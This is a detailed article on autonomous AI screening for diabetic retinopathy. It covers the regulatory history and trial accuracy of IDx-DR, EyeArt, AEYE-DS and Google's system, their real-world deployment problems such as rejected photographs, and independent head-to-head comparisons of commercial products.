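IDx applied in January 2018, and the FDA granted the application on 11 April through its De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Health care providers could use IDx-DR for adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera. They were to immediately refer patients with a positive result, and to retest or refer anyone without a result. IDx-DR carried a warning that if the software can't produce a result even after drops, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. IDx also had to agree which changes to the software would need a new FDA submission.

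The authorisation covers no other eye disease. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It also cleared 13 of 26 people with drusen (fatty deposits under the retina) or wasting of the layer beneath the retina, which can be signs of macular degeneration. IDx did not design the system to find signs of other diseases, so these results aren't errors, but a patient told that the eye test was negative may well conclude that their eyes are healthy.

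IDx accepts liability in its contracts for diagnostic errors, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026). Most sellers of medical AI disclaim liability, which can leave doctors answerable for software they have little control over. Accepting liability makes particular sense for an autonomous system, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't tell when the system's answer is wrong.

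The promise has limits, though. If the system gives no result and the practice fails to refer the patient, the practice is presumably responsible. If the system misses disease, the patient can make a claim only after somebody discovers the error. By then several years may have passed and the disease may have progressed, making it hard to show that it was already referable on the day of the test.

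### One set of photographs, two standards

In the Netherlands, van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device*, ran the system on photographs of people with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System. Abràmoff had also led the US trial. Three retinal specialists graded the photographs by two standards, the international scale and the criteria of EURODIAB, a European diabetes study. Ansari, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, report the sensitivities and specificities:

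| Standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURODIAB | 91% | 84% | 0.94 |
| International scale | 68% | 86% | 0.87 |

The software's output is the same in both rows, and only the definition of referable disease differs. In the other published figures, 30% of the people flagged had referable disease by the international scale, which implies that about 8% of everyone screened had it. By the EURODIAB criteria, less than about 5% of everyone screened must have had it, because almost nobody the software cleared had referable disease. The additional patients counted by the international scale were presumably mild cases, as were most of those missed in the US trial.

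At 68% sensitivity and 86% specificity, the practice with 1,000 patients would miss 32 of its 100 referable cases and get 126 false positives. A buyer who saw only the EURODIAB row would expect only nine missed cases.

The Dutch guideline *Diabetische retinopathie*, published in the Richtlijnendatabase, reports that human graders in the same study had sensitivities of 63% to 92% and specificities of 99% to 100%. IDx-DR's sensitivity was similar, but it raised a false alarm for about one in seven people without referable disease, while the graders raised almost none.

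### Use without eye drops in Germany

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, a system from the Dutch company Thirona. RetCAD gives each eye a score from 0 to 5 instead of a category, so a clinic can choose its own threshold for referral. The study included 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital near Greifswald in north-east Germany. Staff photographed their retinas without dilating drops, and an ophthalmologist examined their eyes through dilated pupils within a week.

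IDx-DR produced an answer for only 1,145 patients (67%). Staff couldn't take any pictures of 98 patients, another 35 had incomplete sets, and the software rejected the pictures of 438. In the table, sensitivity comes before specificity, and the number of referable patients wrongly cleared comes from the published percentages:

| System | Patients with a result | Accuracy on those patients | Accuracy on all 1,716 | Referable patients cleared | Patients needing a specialist |
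|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 1,145 | 90.2% / 83.0% | 52.7% / 56.9% | 18 | 900 |
| RetCAD, usual threshold | 1,618 | 70.4% / 93.9% | 60.1% / 90.4% | 79 | 369 |
| RetCAD, lowered threshold | 1,618 | 93.6% / 69.1% | 79.9% / 66.5% | 17 | 766 |

The last column assumes that every patient without a result sees a specialist.

IDx-DR flagged 165 of the 313 patients with referable disease, a sensitivity of 52.7%. The sensitivity was low mostly because the software gave no result for 130 of these patients; it wrongly cleared only 18. If the hospital sent every patient without a result to a specialist, it would miss only about 6% of referable disease, but more than half of all patients would still need a specialist's examination. The software gave no result more often for patients with referable disease (42%) than for the others (31%).

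At its usual referral threshold, RetCAD missed more than four times as many referable patients as IDx-DR. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold from a score of 2 to 0.1, RetCAD missed about as many as IDx-DR and sent 134 fewer people to a specialist. They chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Thirona supplied the RetCAD analyses free of charge.

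The hospital did not follow the FDA's conditions for using IDx-DR. It did not dilate patients' pupils with drops, and it tested children and people with known or treated retinopathy. The patients had had diabetes for 17 years on average. The result is mainly evidence of what happens when a clinic leaves out part of the procedure. In the studies that Hanhart and colleagues reviewed, 12% to 43% of photographs taken without dilation were ungradable, compared with 3.4% of those taken with it.

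In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues studied 875 patients from the first part of the same period at this hospital. They did not use dilating drops, because these can cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure in some people and an ophthalmologist may not be present at a screening. They also did not let staff retake pictures the software had rejected.

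Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result from the software. Patients whose images it rejected were older, averaging 61 years against 46 for those who got a result. It rejected 47% of a medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after the student took a break of more than six months. A small clinic that tests a few patients a month might never improve on a beginner's rejection rate.

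When IDx-DR did give a grade, it was too high for 41% of patients and too low for 4.8%. Overgrading is safer than undergrading, but it adds to the specialists' workload. Another comparison with RetCAD, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, first excluded 84 patients whose photographs the software rejected. Among the rest, IDx-DR flagged 141 of 142 referable patients and 191 of the 616 others, a specificity of about 69%.

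### EyeArt

In August 2020 the FDA cleared a second autonomous system, EyeArt, from the Californian company Eyenuk (Bryant, 2020, *Eyenuk gets FDA nod for AI-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool*). According to Hanhart and colleagues, its main trial found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for more than mild retinopathy. In the practice with 1,000 patients, EyeArt would miss four cases, against 13 for IDx-DR, and raise 108 false alarms, against 84. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 94%.

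A later study from the Canary Islands, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues, 2025), reported even better results, with EyeArt reaching a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 93.5% in 498 patients. The sensitivity probably describes the detection of any retinopathy, not the decision to refer, because its confidence interval matches a sample of the 189 patients with any retinopathy. EyeArt also tended to grade the disease as more severe than the ophthalmologists did. The number of licences Eyenuk provided determined the size of the study.

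Only one person in the Canary Islands study had unusable photographs, although staff used the same model of camera as in Germany and did not use drops. The average age was 65, so youth can't explain the result. The study's photographers may have been more skilled, or EyeArt may accept poorer pictures. Finding out would require testing both systems on the same photographs, and other teams have run such comparisons.

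### AEYE-DS

AEYE-DS, from the New York company AEYE Health, needs only one picture of each eye and also works with a handheld camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, published three trials of it in August 2026. Like the IDx-DR trial, they used novice operators and an independent reading centre with stereoscopic photographs and OCT:

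| Trial | Camera | Participants | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Topcon NW400 | 517 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 317 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 362 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% |

More than 99% of patients had photographs good enough to produce a result, and only 10% to 12% needed dilating drops. If ordinary clinics can match this, they would avoid much of the difficulty the German hospital had with IDx-DR.

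The trials covered about 880 different people, fewer than the "over 1,200 patients" in the title, which counts the AEYE-2 participants twice because they were a subset of those in AEYE-1. The published percentages also imply that the accuracy figures for AEYE-1 are based on 462 people, of whom 57 had referable disease, and that the system missed four of those 57. The figures exclude 55 participants (11%), only about four of them because of poor photographs. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues mention a small number of patients whom staff could not screen.

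The first affiliation listed on the paper is AEYE Health, which keeps the data private, and another is a regulatory consultancy. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present AEYE-DS's sensitivity of 93% as an advance on IDx-DR's 87%, but with so few diseased participants a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. They also describe EyeArt's diagnostic profile as very similar to IDx-DR's, although EyeArt's main trial found a sensitivity of 96%, higher than that of AEYE-DS.

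Their argument about cameras is stronger. They cite a trial of another handheld camera, the RetinaVue 700, in which an AI system had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* shows that the system was LumineticsGo, a version of IDx-DR that uses one picture of each eye. It had much the same image quality check as the original, but its pictures had less contrast and covered less of the retina. A good result with the desktop camera evidently can't be assumed to hold for a handheld one without a new trial.

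### The position in the United States in 2026

The authorisation of IDx-DR created a device category that other companies could enter by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AEYE Health did so in November 2022, for the Topcon camera only (Innolitics, 2022), and again in 2024. At the end of May 2026, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page listed three companies in the category: Digital Diagnostics, Eyenuk and AEYE Health.

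Few patients have been screened with any of these systems. According to Hanhart and colleagues, Digital Diagnostics reports that over 1,000 clinics have its product, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put the combined share of IDx-DR and EyeArt at less than 0.1% of US screenings. The latter estimate comes from AEYE Health, which has an interest in describing its rivals as little used.

The FDA's page lists one adverse event for the whole category, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. It doesn't identify the product or the cause, which could have been missed glaucoma or a reaction to dilating drops. Having only one report is weak evidence of safety, because a patient with missed retinopathy may not lose sight for years, and someone would then have to connect the loss with an old test to report it.

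## Google's system in clinics in Thailand and India

Unlike IDx-DR, Google's system was used with cameras from several makers, in clinics in Thailand and India. The system, called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), is a successor of the 2016 network. It has the CE mark, but Google is not among the three companies on the FDA's list.

### Before the system arrived

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes a year. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put screening coverage at around 50%.

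Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to learn how the software would fit into their work. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, and an ophthalmologist, usually somewhere else, decided who needed a referral. Most nurses felt able to say whether an eye had retinopathy but not how severe it was. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches that covered several weeks, and got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days, sometimes within hours. The wait for a batch to fill may explain why MIT Technology Review reported delays of up to ten weeks.

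Besides speed, the nurses hoped to learn from the system's grades. One told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us," and several wanted evidence to show those who dismissed their readings.

### One photograph in five refused

Google's system returned a result in minutes, but only for photographs that passed its quality check. In the Thai clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. Without eye drops, a patient's pupils open wide only in a dark room, and a narrow pupil lets too little of the camera's flash reach the retina.

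Slow internet connections also caused delays because the clinics had to upload every photograph for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

At first, a patient whose photograph the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The trip could mean losing a day's work and was hard for anyone without a car. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

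A strict image-quality rule improves laboratory results by excluding the hard cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network catches 95% of referable disease in clear photographs and 75% in poor ones, and a fifth of the diseased eyes have poor photographs. If it grades everything, its sensitivity is 91%. If it rejects the poor photographs, its published sensitivity is 95%, but that figure doesn't account for the journeys the rejected patients have to make. Google's 2016 study also left ungradable photographs out of its main results.

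The rule also requires nurses to tell patients to make a trip that the nurses may think is pointless. A nurse who expects to do this with one patient in five has a reason to avoid the system, especially with patients who would find the journey hardest. Those patients would then also miss the system's quick result.

Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review photographs the system had rejected, alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the patient being referred automatically. This spared some patients a journey, but it took up specialists' time, which the system was meant to save.

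Beede stressed that the system let nurses identify a positive result immediately and confidently, which led to quicker referrals. She told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. She said patients didn't much mind whether a person or a computer read their photographs and cared more about what the visit would be like. The nurses' complaints were also about the visit, specifically the queue, the internet connection and the extra journey.

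Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, told the magazine that an AI system should fit into a process in which people discuss uncertainty instead of simply rejecting it. His IDx-DR refers patients whose photographs it can't read, so clinics that use it face the same problem.

### The prospective study in Thailand

The field study examined how the system fitted into clinics. A larger study that ran alongside it measured the system's accuracy, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) report it in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine primary care sites in the national screening programme used the system on adults with diabetes who were due for screening. The analysis covers 7,651 patients. The researchers excluded people with known severe retinopathy or macular oedema, people who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina,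 and people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph.

The system gave its result and referral advice on the spot. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists then read every photograph as well. A panel of three US retina specialists supplied the reference standard. The target was vision-threatening disease, meaning grade 3 or 4 or macular oedema:

| | Google's system | Regional retina specialists |
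|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7%) |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found more disease than the specialists did and raised about as many false alarms. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). However, the confidence intervals are too wide for the accuracy figures to be based on all 7,651 patients. They would fit a sample of about 1,200, including about 200 with vision-threatening disease.

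The programme's routine graders are not retina specialists, so the study doesn't show how the system compares with the people it would replace. It also doesn't show what would happen without the specialists' check. If the system and the specialists missed patients independently, both would miss about 1.3% of the diseased patients (8.6% of 15.2%). The real figure is probably higher, since people and software both tend to miss faint signs.

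The result suggests that the system kept most of its accuracy when it moved from stored photographs to live use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, list an earlier Thai study that ran it on photographs from two successive rounds of screening. Its sensitivity for the same kind of disease was 95.0% in one round and 90.1% in the other, and its specificity was about 98% in both. The system therefore raised roughly twice as many false alarms in live use as on those photographs.

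Staff referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients (31.5%) because of retinopathy, macular oedema, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight. If the ministry met its 60% goal and referred patients at this rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist, although general ophthalmologists could see many of these patients.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary published with the study, calls several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance after an immediate result and less work for human graders. Yuan and Lee also list practical problems that had no tested solution: slow internet, faults with cameras and operators, and no common electronic record system. Their most serious objection is that a health system may have no specialist appointments for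 the patients the software finds. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues themselves conclude that anyone introducing such a system has to take local conditions and workflows into account.

### Checking the system after launch in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large hospital group in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, adopted the system with Google and its sister company Verily. Aravind's chief medical officer, R. Kim, said in Insight News' *Verily rolls out AI screening and diagnosis in India* (2019) that the system would let the hospital screen more people and give doctors like him more time for treatment. By the time Brant and colleagues wrote their study, the system had screened more than 600,000 patients there.

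Staff at Aravind's sites try up to three times to photograph the eye without drops, and dilate the pupils if every attempt is ungradable. They refer a patient if the system finds macular oedema or retinopathy of grade 2 or worse in either eye, or if it can't grade one of the eyes.

To check the system in use, the researchers drew about 400 photographs at random roughly once a quarter, from all the places that used it. The published results cover the Aravind patients seen between January 2019 and July 2023: 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph and discussed their disagreements. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three reached a consensus. On the photographs that were good enough to grade, the system performed as follows:

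| Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 or 4 | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Grade 3 or 4, or macular oedema | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Of the 146 eyes with grade 3 or 4 retinopathy, the system graded four as grade 2 and, judging from the published percentages, refused to grade about 13 others. Both results lead to a referral, so Brant and colleagues report that the system missed none of these patients in a way that mattered. The refusal rule triggered the referral for about one in eleven of these eyes, which is the best argument for keeping the rule. When macular oedema is included, the system missed about 15 of 398 eyes, all of which had oedema.

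The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. At least 351 of the 947 photographs the system rejected were therefore good enough for a person to grade. Patients over 60 had a photograph rejected 32.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% for younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect the cause is clouded lenses and pupils that didn't open fully. Google set the rejection threshold to favour accurate grading of the photographs that pass, but Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle set its own.

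### What a random sample can miss

Few AI products for eyes have any published checks from after their launch, and Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large-scale check. Random sampling was a good choice because it also tests photographs that the system cleared. Reviewing only flagged patients would not reveal the ones the system missed.

A random sample contains few severe eyes, however. Aravind's share of the sample averaged about 240 photographs every three months, of which about eight showed grade 3 or 4. If the system had begun to miss one in four such eyes, the researchers might have seen two misses in three months and attributed them to chance. A faulty camera at one clinic could go unnoticed even more easily, because the 45 sites contributed an average of about 100 photographs each in four and a half years, three of them severe. Sampling more photographs from small sites,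 or more of those that the system had barely cleared, would make such problems easier to find.

The system missed none of the 146 severe cases, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with grade 3 or 4. At a miss rate of 2%, about 450 more patients with these grades would have received a negative result.

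Leaving out photographs without a consensus removes some of the hardest cases, which probably makes the system look more accurate. The graders also saw the same flat photographs as the software, so neither could detect disease outside the picture or swelling without hard exudates, as Brant and colleagues acknowledge. The check doesn't cover what happened after referral, so it can't show how many of the 22,200 saw a specialist.

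### Following 1,000 patients

At the rates reported in India, if 1,000 patients each had one photograph taken, the system would reject 209 of the photographs. It would find retinopathy of grade 2 or worse in 149, find macular oedema alone in up to 51 more, and clear the rest. The 51 is an upper limit because the published counts don't show how many patients had both findings.

The human graders could read 869 of the 1,000 photographs, and 88 of those showed sight-threatening disease (grade 3 or 4, or macular edema). If the disease was equally common among the 131 unreadable photographs, there would be about 13 more cases, or 101 in all. This is probably an underestimate, because poor photographs tend to come from sicker eyes.

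| Result | Patients | With sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph refused, patient referred | 209 | 21 |
| Disease found, patient referred | 149–200 | 77 |
| Cleared | 591–642 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 101 |

More patients are referred because the system rejected their photograph than because it detected signs of disease. Among patients referred for signs of disease, about two or three travel for each case of sight-threatening disease, compared with ten among those whose photographs were rejected.

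The software misses three cases. Finding the other 98 depends on patients keeping their appointments, and if one in thirty stayed away, the programme would lose about three more. Patients whose photographs the software rejected probably have the least reason to go, since nobody has told them that anything is wrong. If half of them stayed at home, along with a tenth of those with a finding (invented rates), the programme would lose about 18 cases. Attendance can change, though. In a Tanzanian trial, patients who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

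The amended Thai procedure would most help patients whose photographs the system rejected. A remote grader could read at least 77 of the 209 rejected photographs, and most of those patients would not need to travel. Up to 132 patients would still need a better photograph or an examination, though staff could retake some of the photographs on the same visit using pupil-dilating drops.

The example may understate the number of refusals, because staff refer a patient if either eye is ungradable, which would raise the number to as many as 374 if the two eyes' photographs failed independently. But it may overstate the number if some refused photographs were first attempts followed by better ones. The Thai field study also counted photographs, so neither study gives the share of patients who left without a grade.

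### In 2026

In October 2024 Google licensed the system to three companies, Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, the companies' target is six million screenings over ten years, free to patients, and they are responsible for obtaining local regulatory approval. Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, reports that Thailand's share is about one million and that six million Thais have diabetes. One million screenings over ten years would cover fewer than 2% of them a year.

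Sunny Virmani of Google said in CIO Insider India's *Google Licenses Its AI Model to Forus Health & AuroLab in India* (2024) that the licensees will "own, operate, deploy, and maintain" the model. Presumably they will also have to continue the quarterly checks, which Brant and colleagues, including Virmani, call costly but recommend to every maker of medical AI. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* explains that such checks are needed because patients and conditions can change after a launch and affect performance unexpectedly.

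By March 2026 the system had provided more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, according to Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*. The count was 600,000 when Google announced the licences, which suggests a pace of roughly 280,000 a year, less than half of what the ten-year target requires. Hassidim and Chou, who are vice presidents at Google, also write that patients get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but that is the time when everything works. The Thai nurse described getting through ten patients in two hours when the same system was on a slow connection.

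India's public clinics can also use systems other than Google's. MadhuNetrAI, which the non-profit Wadhwani AI developed with the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, has supported the screening of more than 10,000 patients at 40 facilities, according to BioVoice News' *Wadhwani AI and AIIMS' MadhuNetrAI wins top recognition*. Buyers can't assume that all systems are equally accurate. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0% among several systems tested for Indian public health services.

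## Commercial systems compared on the same patients in the United States and England

IDx-DR, EyeArt, AEYE-DS and Google's system all have good published results, but those results come from different patients, cameras and graders, so a buyer can't use them to tell which product is best. Independent teams have therefore run several products on the same photographs, first from US military veterans and later from two years of a London screening programme.

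### Seven algorithms on veterans' photographs

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) collected 311,604 photographs of 23,724 consecutive patients at Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. Five companies supplied seven algorithms, only one of which had FDA approval. According to the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review, staff routinely dilated patients' pupils in Atlanta but not in Seattle, so the study tested the algorithms on both kinds of photograph.

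Lee and colleagues compared the algorithms with the graders at the hospitals' remote screening service, who had already graded the photographs. For the reference standard, two experts regraded the photographs from 735 visits, and a retina specialist settled disagreements. The team had chosen these visits to include extra diseased and ungradable cases.

The hospitals' graders caught 82.2% of retinopathy cases of any severity. Five of the seven algorithms did about as well or better, and two did significantly worse. Only one of the five also matched the graders' specificity. One weakness of the comparison is that people may have produced some of the original grades with the help of software.

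Lee and colleagues labelled the algorithms A to G without saying which company made each one. Companies were presumably more willing to take part if nobody could trace a poor result to them. But a hospital reading the study couldn't tell which algorithm had matched the graders on both measures, or whether it already owned one of the two that missed more disease than the graders did.

The study still helped to establish how to run such tests. Lee and colleagues recommended that researchers choose the photographs, run the software and analyse the results without the companies' involvement. Macdonald and colleagues say that companies' own studies have given different results from independent ones, possibly because a company may leave out poor photographs or choose a set that is cheap and quick to get.

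### Eight products in a London screening programme

Rudnicka and colleagues followed this approach on a much larger scale and published the results under the products' names. They gave 25 invited companies 15 months to submit software, and eight accepted. IDx-DR, RetCAD and Google's system were invited but did not take part, so the study doesn't show how they compare with the eight. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have stayed away for fear of a poor result, which would make the participants better than the market as a whole.

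The photographs came from all 202,886 visits that 126,365 people made to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. They comprised about 1.2 million images. No company had used these images for training, and the software ran on a secure server without access to the human grades. One of the companies, NEC, also makes the program the service uses to store its photographs and grades.

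The analysis covers the 201,438 visits with complete grades, of which 24,479 were referable. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. A visit counted as referable if that grade was R2 (pre-proliferative), R3 (proliferative) or M1 (disease at the macula).

| Product | Referable visits flagged | Proliferative visits flagged | Healthy visits flagged | All visits flagged |
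|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

EyeArt caught almost as much referable disease as NEC and flagged fewer than half as many healthy visits, meaning those with no sign of retinopathy or maculopathy. The products therefore differ in more than where each company set its threshold. DRISTi and Remidio caught the same share of referable disease, but DRISTi flagged more than four times as many healthy visits.

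Most of the variation in sensitivity comes from visits where patients had only background retinopathy together with signs of disease at the macula. These made up about three-quarters of the referable visits (18,620), and the products caught between 79.5% and 98.3% of them. The range for pre-proliferative disease was much narrower, from 96.7% to 99.8%. Graders often disagree about mild maculopathy, so a different grader might have agreed with the software on some of the "misses".

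Measuring patients' vision can help with this group. When Rudnicka and colleagues also sent a human grader every visit at which the patient's vision was 6/12 or worse, sensitivity for referable disease rose to between 87% and 99%, and the share of visits flagged rose to between 35% and 77%. Screening staff already measure vision, so this would add little work apart from the extra grading.

The study also gives an idea of how much harm the misses might do. Among 18,887 referable visits by people with good vision, each product cleared five to 24 that had led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy, and another six to 56 that had led to some other hospital referral. Most of the other patients the products cleared had gone to a local imaging clinic for review after one, three or six months.

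### Handing over whatever the software can't clear

Rudnicka and colleagues tested the products for triage before human grading, in which the software clears the visits it classifies as healthy and people grade the rest. Photographs that the software can't assess and technical failures count as positive, because somebody has to find out what went wrong. If a cataract is hiding the retina, for example, the patient needs a slit-lamp examination.

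This is a form of deferral, but it differs from the experiments that ranked photographs by the network's uncertainty. The software makes the final decision only on visits it classifies as healthy. A person grades the rest, including visits with obvious proliferative disease as well as doubtful ones, so no patient is sent to hospital based on the software's grade alone. The design suits a disease in which a miss is worse than a false alarm, though people still have to grade many cases that the software already recognised correctly.

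Counting failures as positive also affects the scores. A product that crashed on every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% but save no work, so sensitivity has to be read alongside the share of visits flagged.

The rule protects patients only if the software recognises a bad photograph. Human graders found 5,622 visits ungradable. By estimates from the published percentages, EyeArt flagged about 95% of these, NEC about 84% and MONA only a little over a third. MONA cleared about 3,500 visits whose photographs people could not grade. In the current programme those patients would have had a slit-lamp examination. Software may be able to read some photographs that people can't, but nobody knows how many of these patients had disease.

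Google's system, by contrast, rejected many photographs in India that people could grade, and in Thailand its rejections at first sent patients on extra journeys. MONA's tendency to accept blurred photographs would be harder to notice, because a patient with such a photograph graded as healthy is just invited to the next screening.

### How much work remains for people

England's programme already gives a random 10% of the visits that its first graders call healthy to a second grader. Suppose that it did the same with visits cleared by software. MONA and NEC would then divide the two years of visits like this:

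| | MONA | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | 45,860 | 147,957 |
| Random tenth of the cleared visits | 15,558 | 5,348 |
| Visits for people to grade | 61,418 (30%) | 153,305 (76%) |
| Referable visits wrongly cleared | about 3,870 | about 320 |
| Pre-proliferative or proliferative visits wrongly cleared | about 125 | about 20 |

The last two rows come from the published percentages and don't account for the random check, which would find about a tenth of the misses.

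Choosing NEC over MONA means grading about 92,000 more visits to find about 3,550 more referable ones, or about 26 extra visits for each one found. Only about 105 of the extra cases have pre-proliferative or proliferative disease, which means nearly 900 extra visits graded for each. Whether the extra grading is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm results from finding mild maculopathy late.

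EyeArt offers a better compromise than either. People would have to grade about 108,000 visits (54%), and the software would wrongly clear about 440 referable visits, roughly 20 of them with pre-proliferative or proliferative disease.

The saving also depends on whether the software replaces the first graders or filters visits for them, showing them only those it flags. Judging by the final grades, second graders would currently see roughly 75,000 visits in the London sample. If NEC replaced the first graders, second graders would see about 153,000. The programme would save about 201,000 first gradings, but its more experienced staff would do the remaining work.

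Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that software could cut human grading by up to 80%. Only MONA comes close (77% before the random check), and its sensitivity is just below the 85% England expects of human graders. The three products with the highest sensitivity would cut the number of visits that need human grading by 27% to 52%, also before the random check. Rudnicka and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that triage could save the NHS £8–10 million a year, but that estimate is based on older software, and they call for a new calculation.

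### The comparison with human graders

Rudnicka and colleagues examined how human graders performed at the first stage, using eight years of records from two London programmes. The graders classed 5,567 of 5,773 visits with active proliferative disease as referable (96.4%). This share was almost the same in both programmes but fell with age, from 99.4% in patients under 30 to 91.7% in those 75 and over.

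The programme's method of final grading makes first graders look more accurate than they are. When a first grader calls a visit healthy, there is a 90% chance that nobody looks at it again and that grade becomes final. If the grader missed new vessels, the patient is recorded as healthy, and software that detected the vessels would be counted as giving a false alarm. For every such miss that the random check finds, about nine others probably go undetected.

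Rudnicka and colleagues think it unlikely that first graders missed many proliferative cases. The UK National Screening Committee's review agrees that the reference standard is biased towards the first graders and adds that the software's accuracy may be higher than reported.

Another feature of the comparison favours the software. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a product as correct if it flagged a proliferative visit for any reason, including a failure to read the picture. The 96.4% counts a first grader as correct only if they classed the visit as referable. But a first grader who mistakes proliferative disease for background retinopathy still passes the visit to a second grader, just as the software would. The fairer human figure is the share of visits at which the first grader saw any retinopathy at all. For the two study years it was:

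| Disease | First grader classed it as referable | First grader saw some retinopathy | Range of the eight products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-proliferative | 95.4% | 99.4% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Proliferative | 95.8% | 98.4% | 95.8–99.5% |

By the first measure, all eight products do at least as well as people, which is how Rudnicka and colleagues summarise the result. By the second, only NEC and EyeArt do better than people on both kinds of disease, and by about a point at most. EyeCheckup does better only on pre-proliferative disease, and DRISTi only on proliferative disease. The others miss slightly more cases of serious disease than the first human grader would, unless undetected human misses make up the difference.

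### Lighter and darker skin in the Kaggle images

Because the colour of the retina varies with ethnicity, a network trained mostly on one group may do worse on another. *The Ethical and Societal Considerations for the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* notes, for example, that about 96% of the participants were white in a collection used in many studies of another eye disease, macular degeneration. Developers often can't check for this problem. Fewer than 20% of public collections of retinal images record patients' age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*.

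Burlina and colleagues (2021) deliberately created such an imbalance to test its effect. The Kaggle images come without ethnicity data, so they inferred from the photographs whether each patient had lighter or darker skin. They then removed all the photographs of referable disease in darker-skinned people from the training set. The network trained on the rest was less accurate for darker-skinned patients than for lighter-skinned ones.

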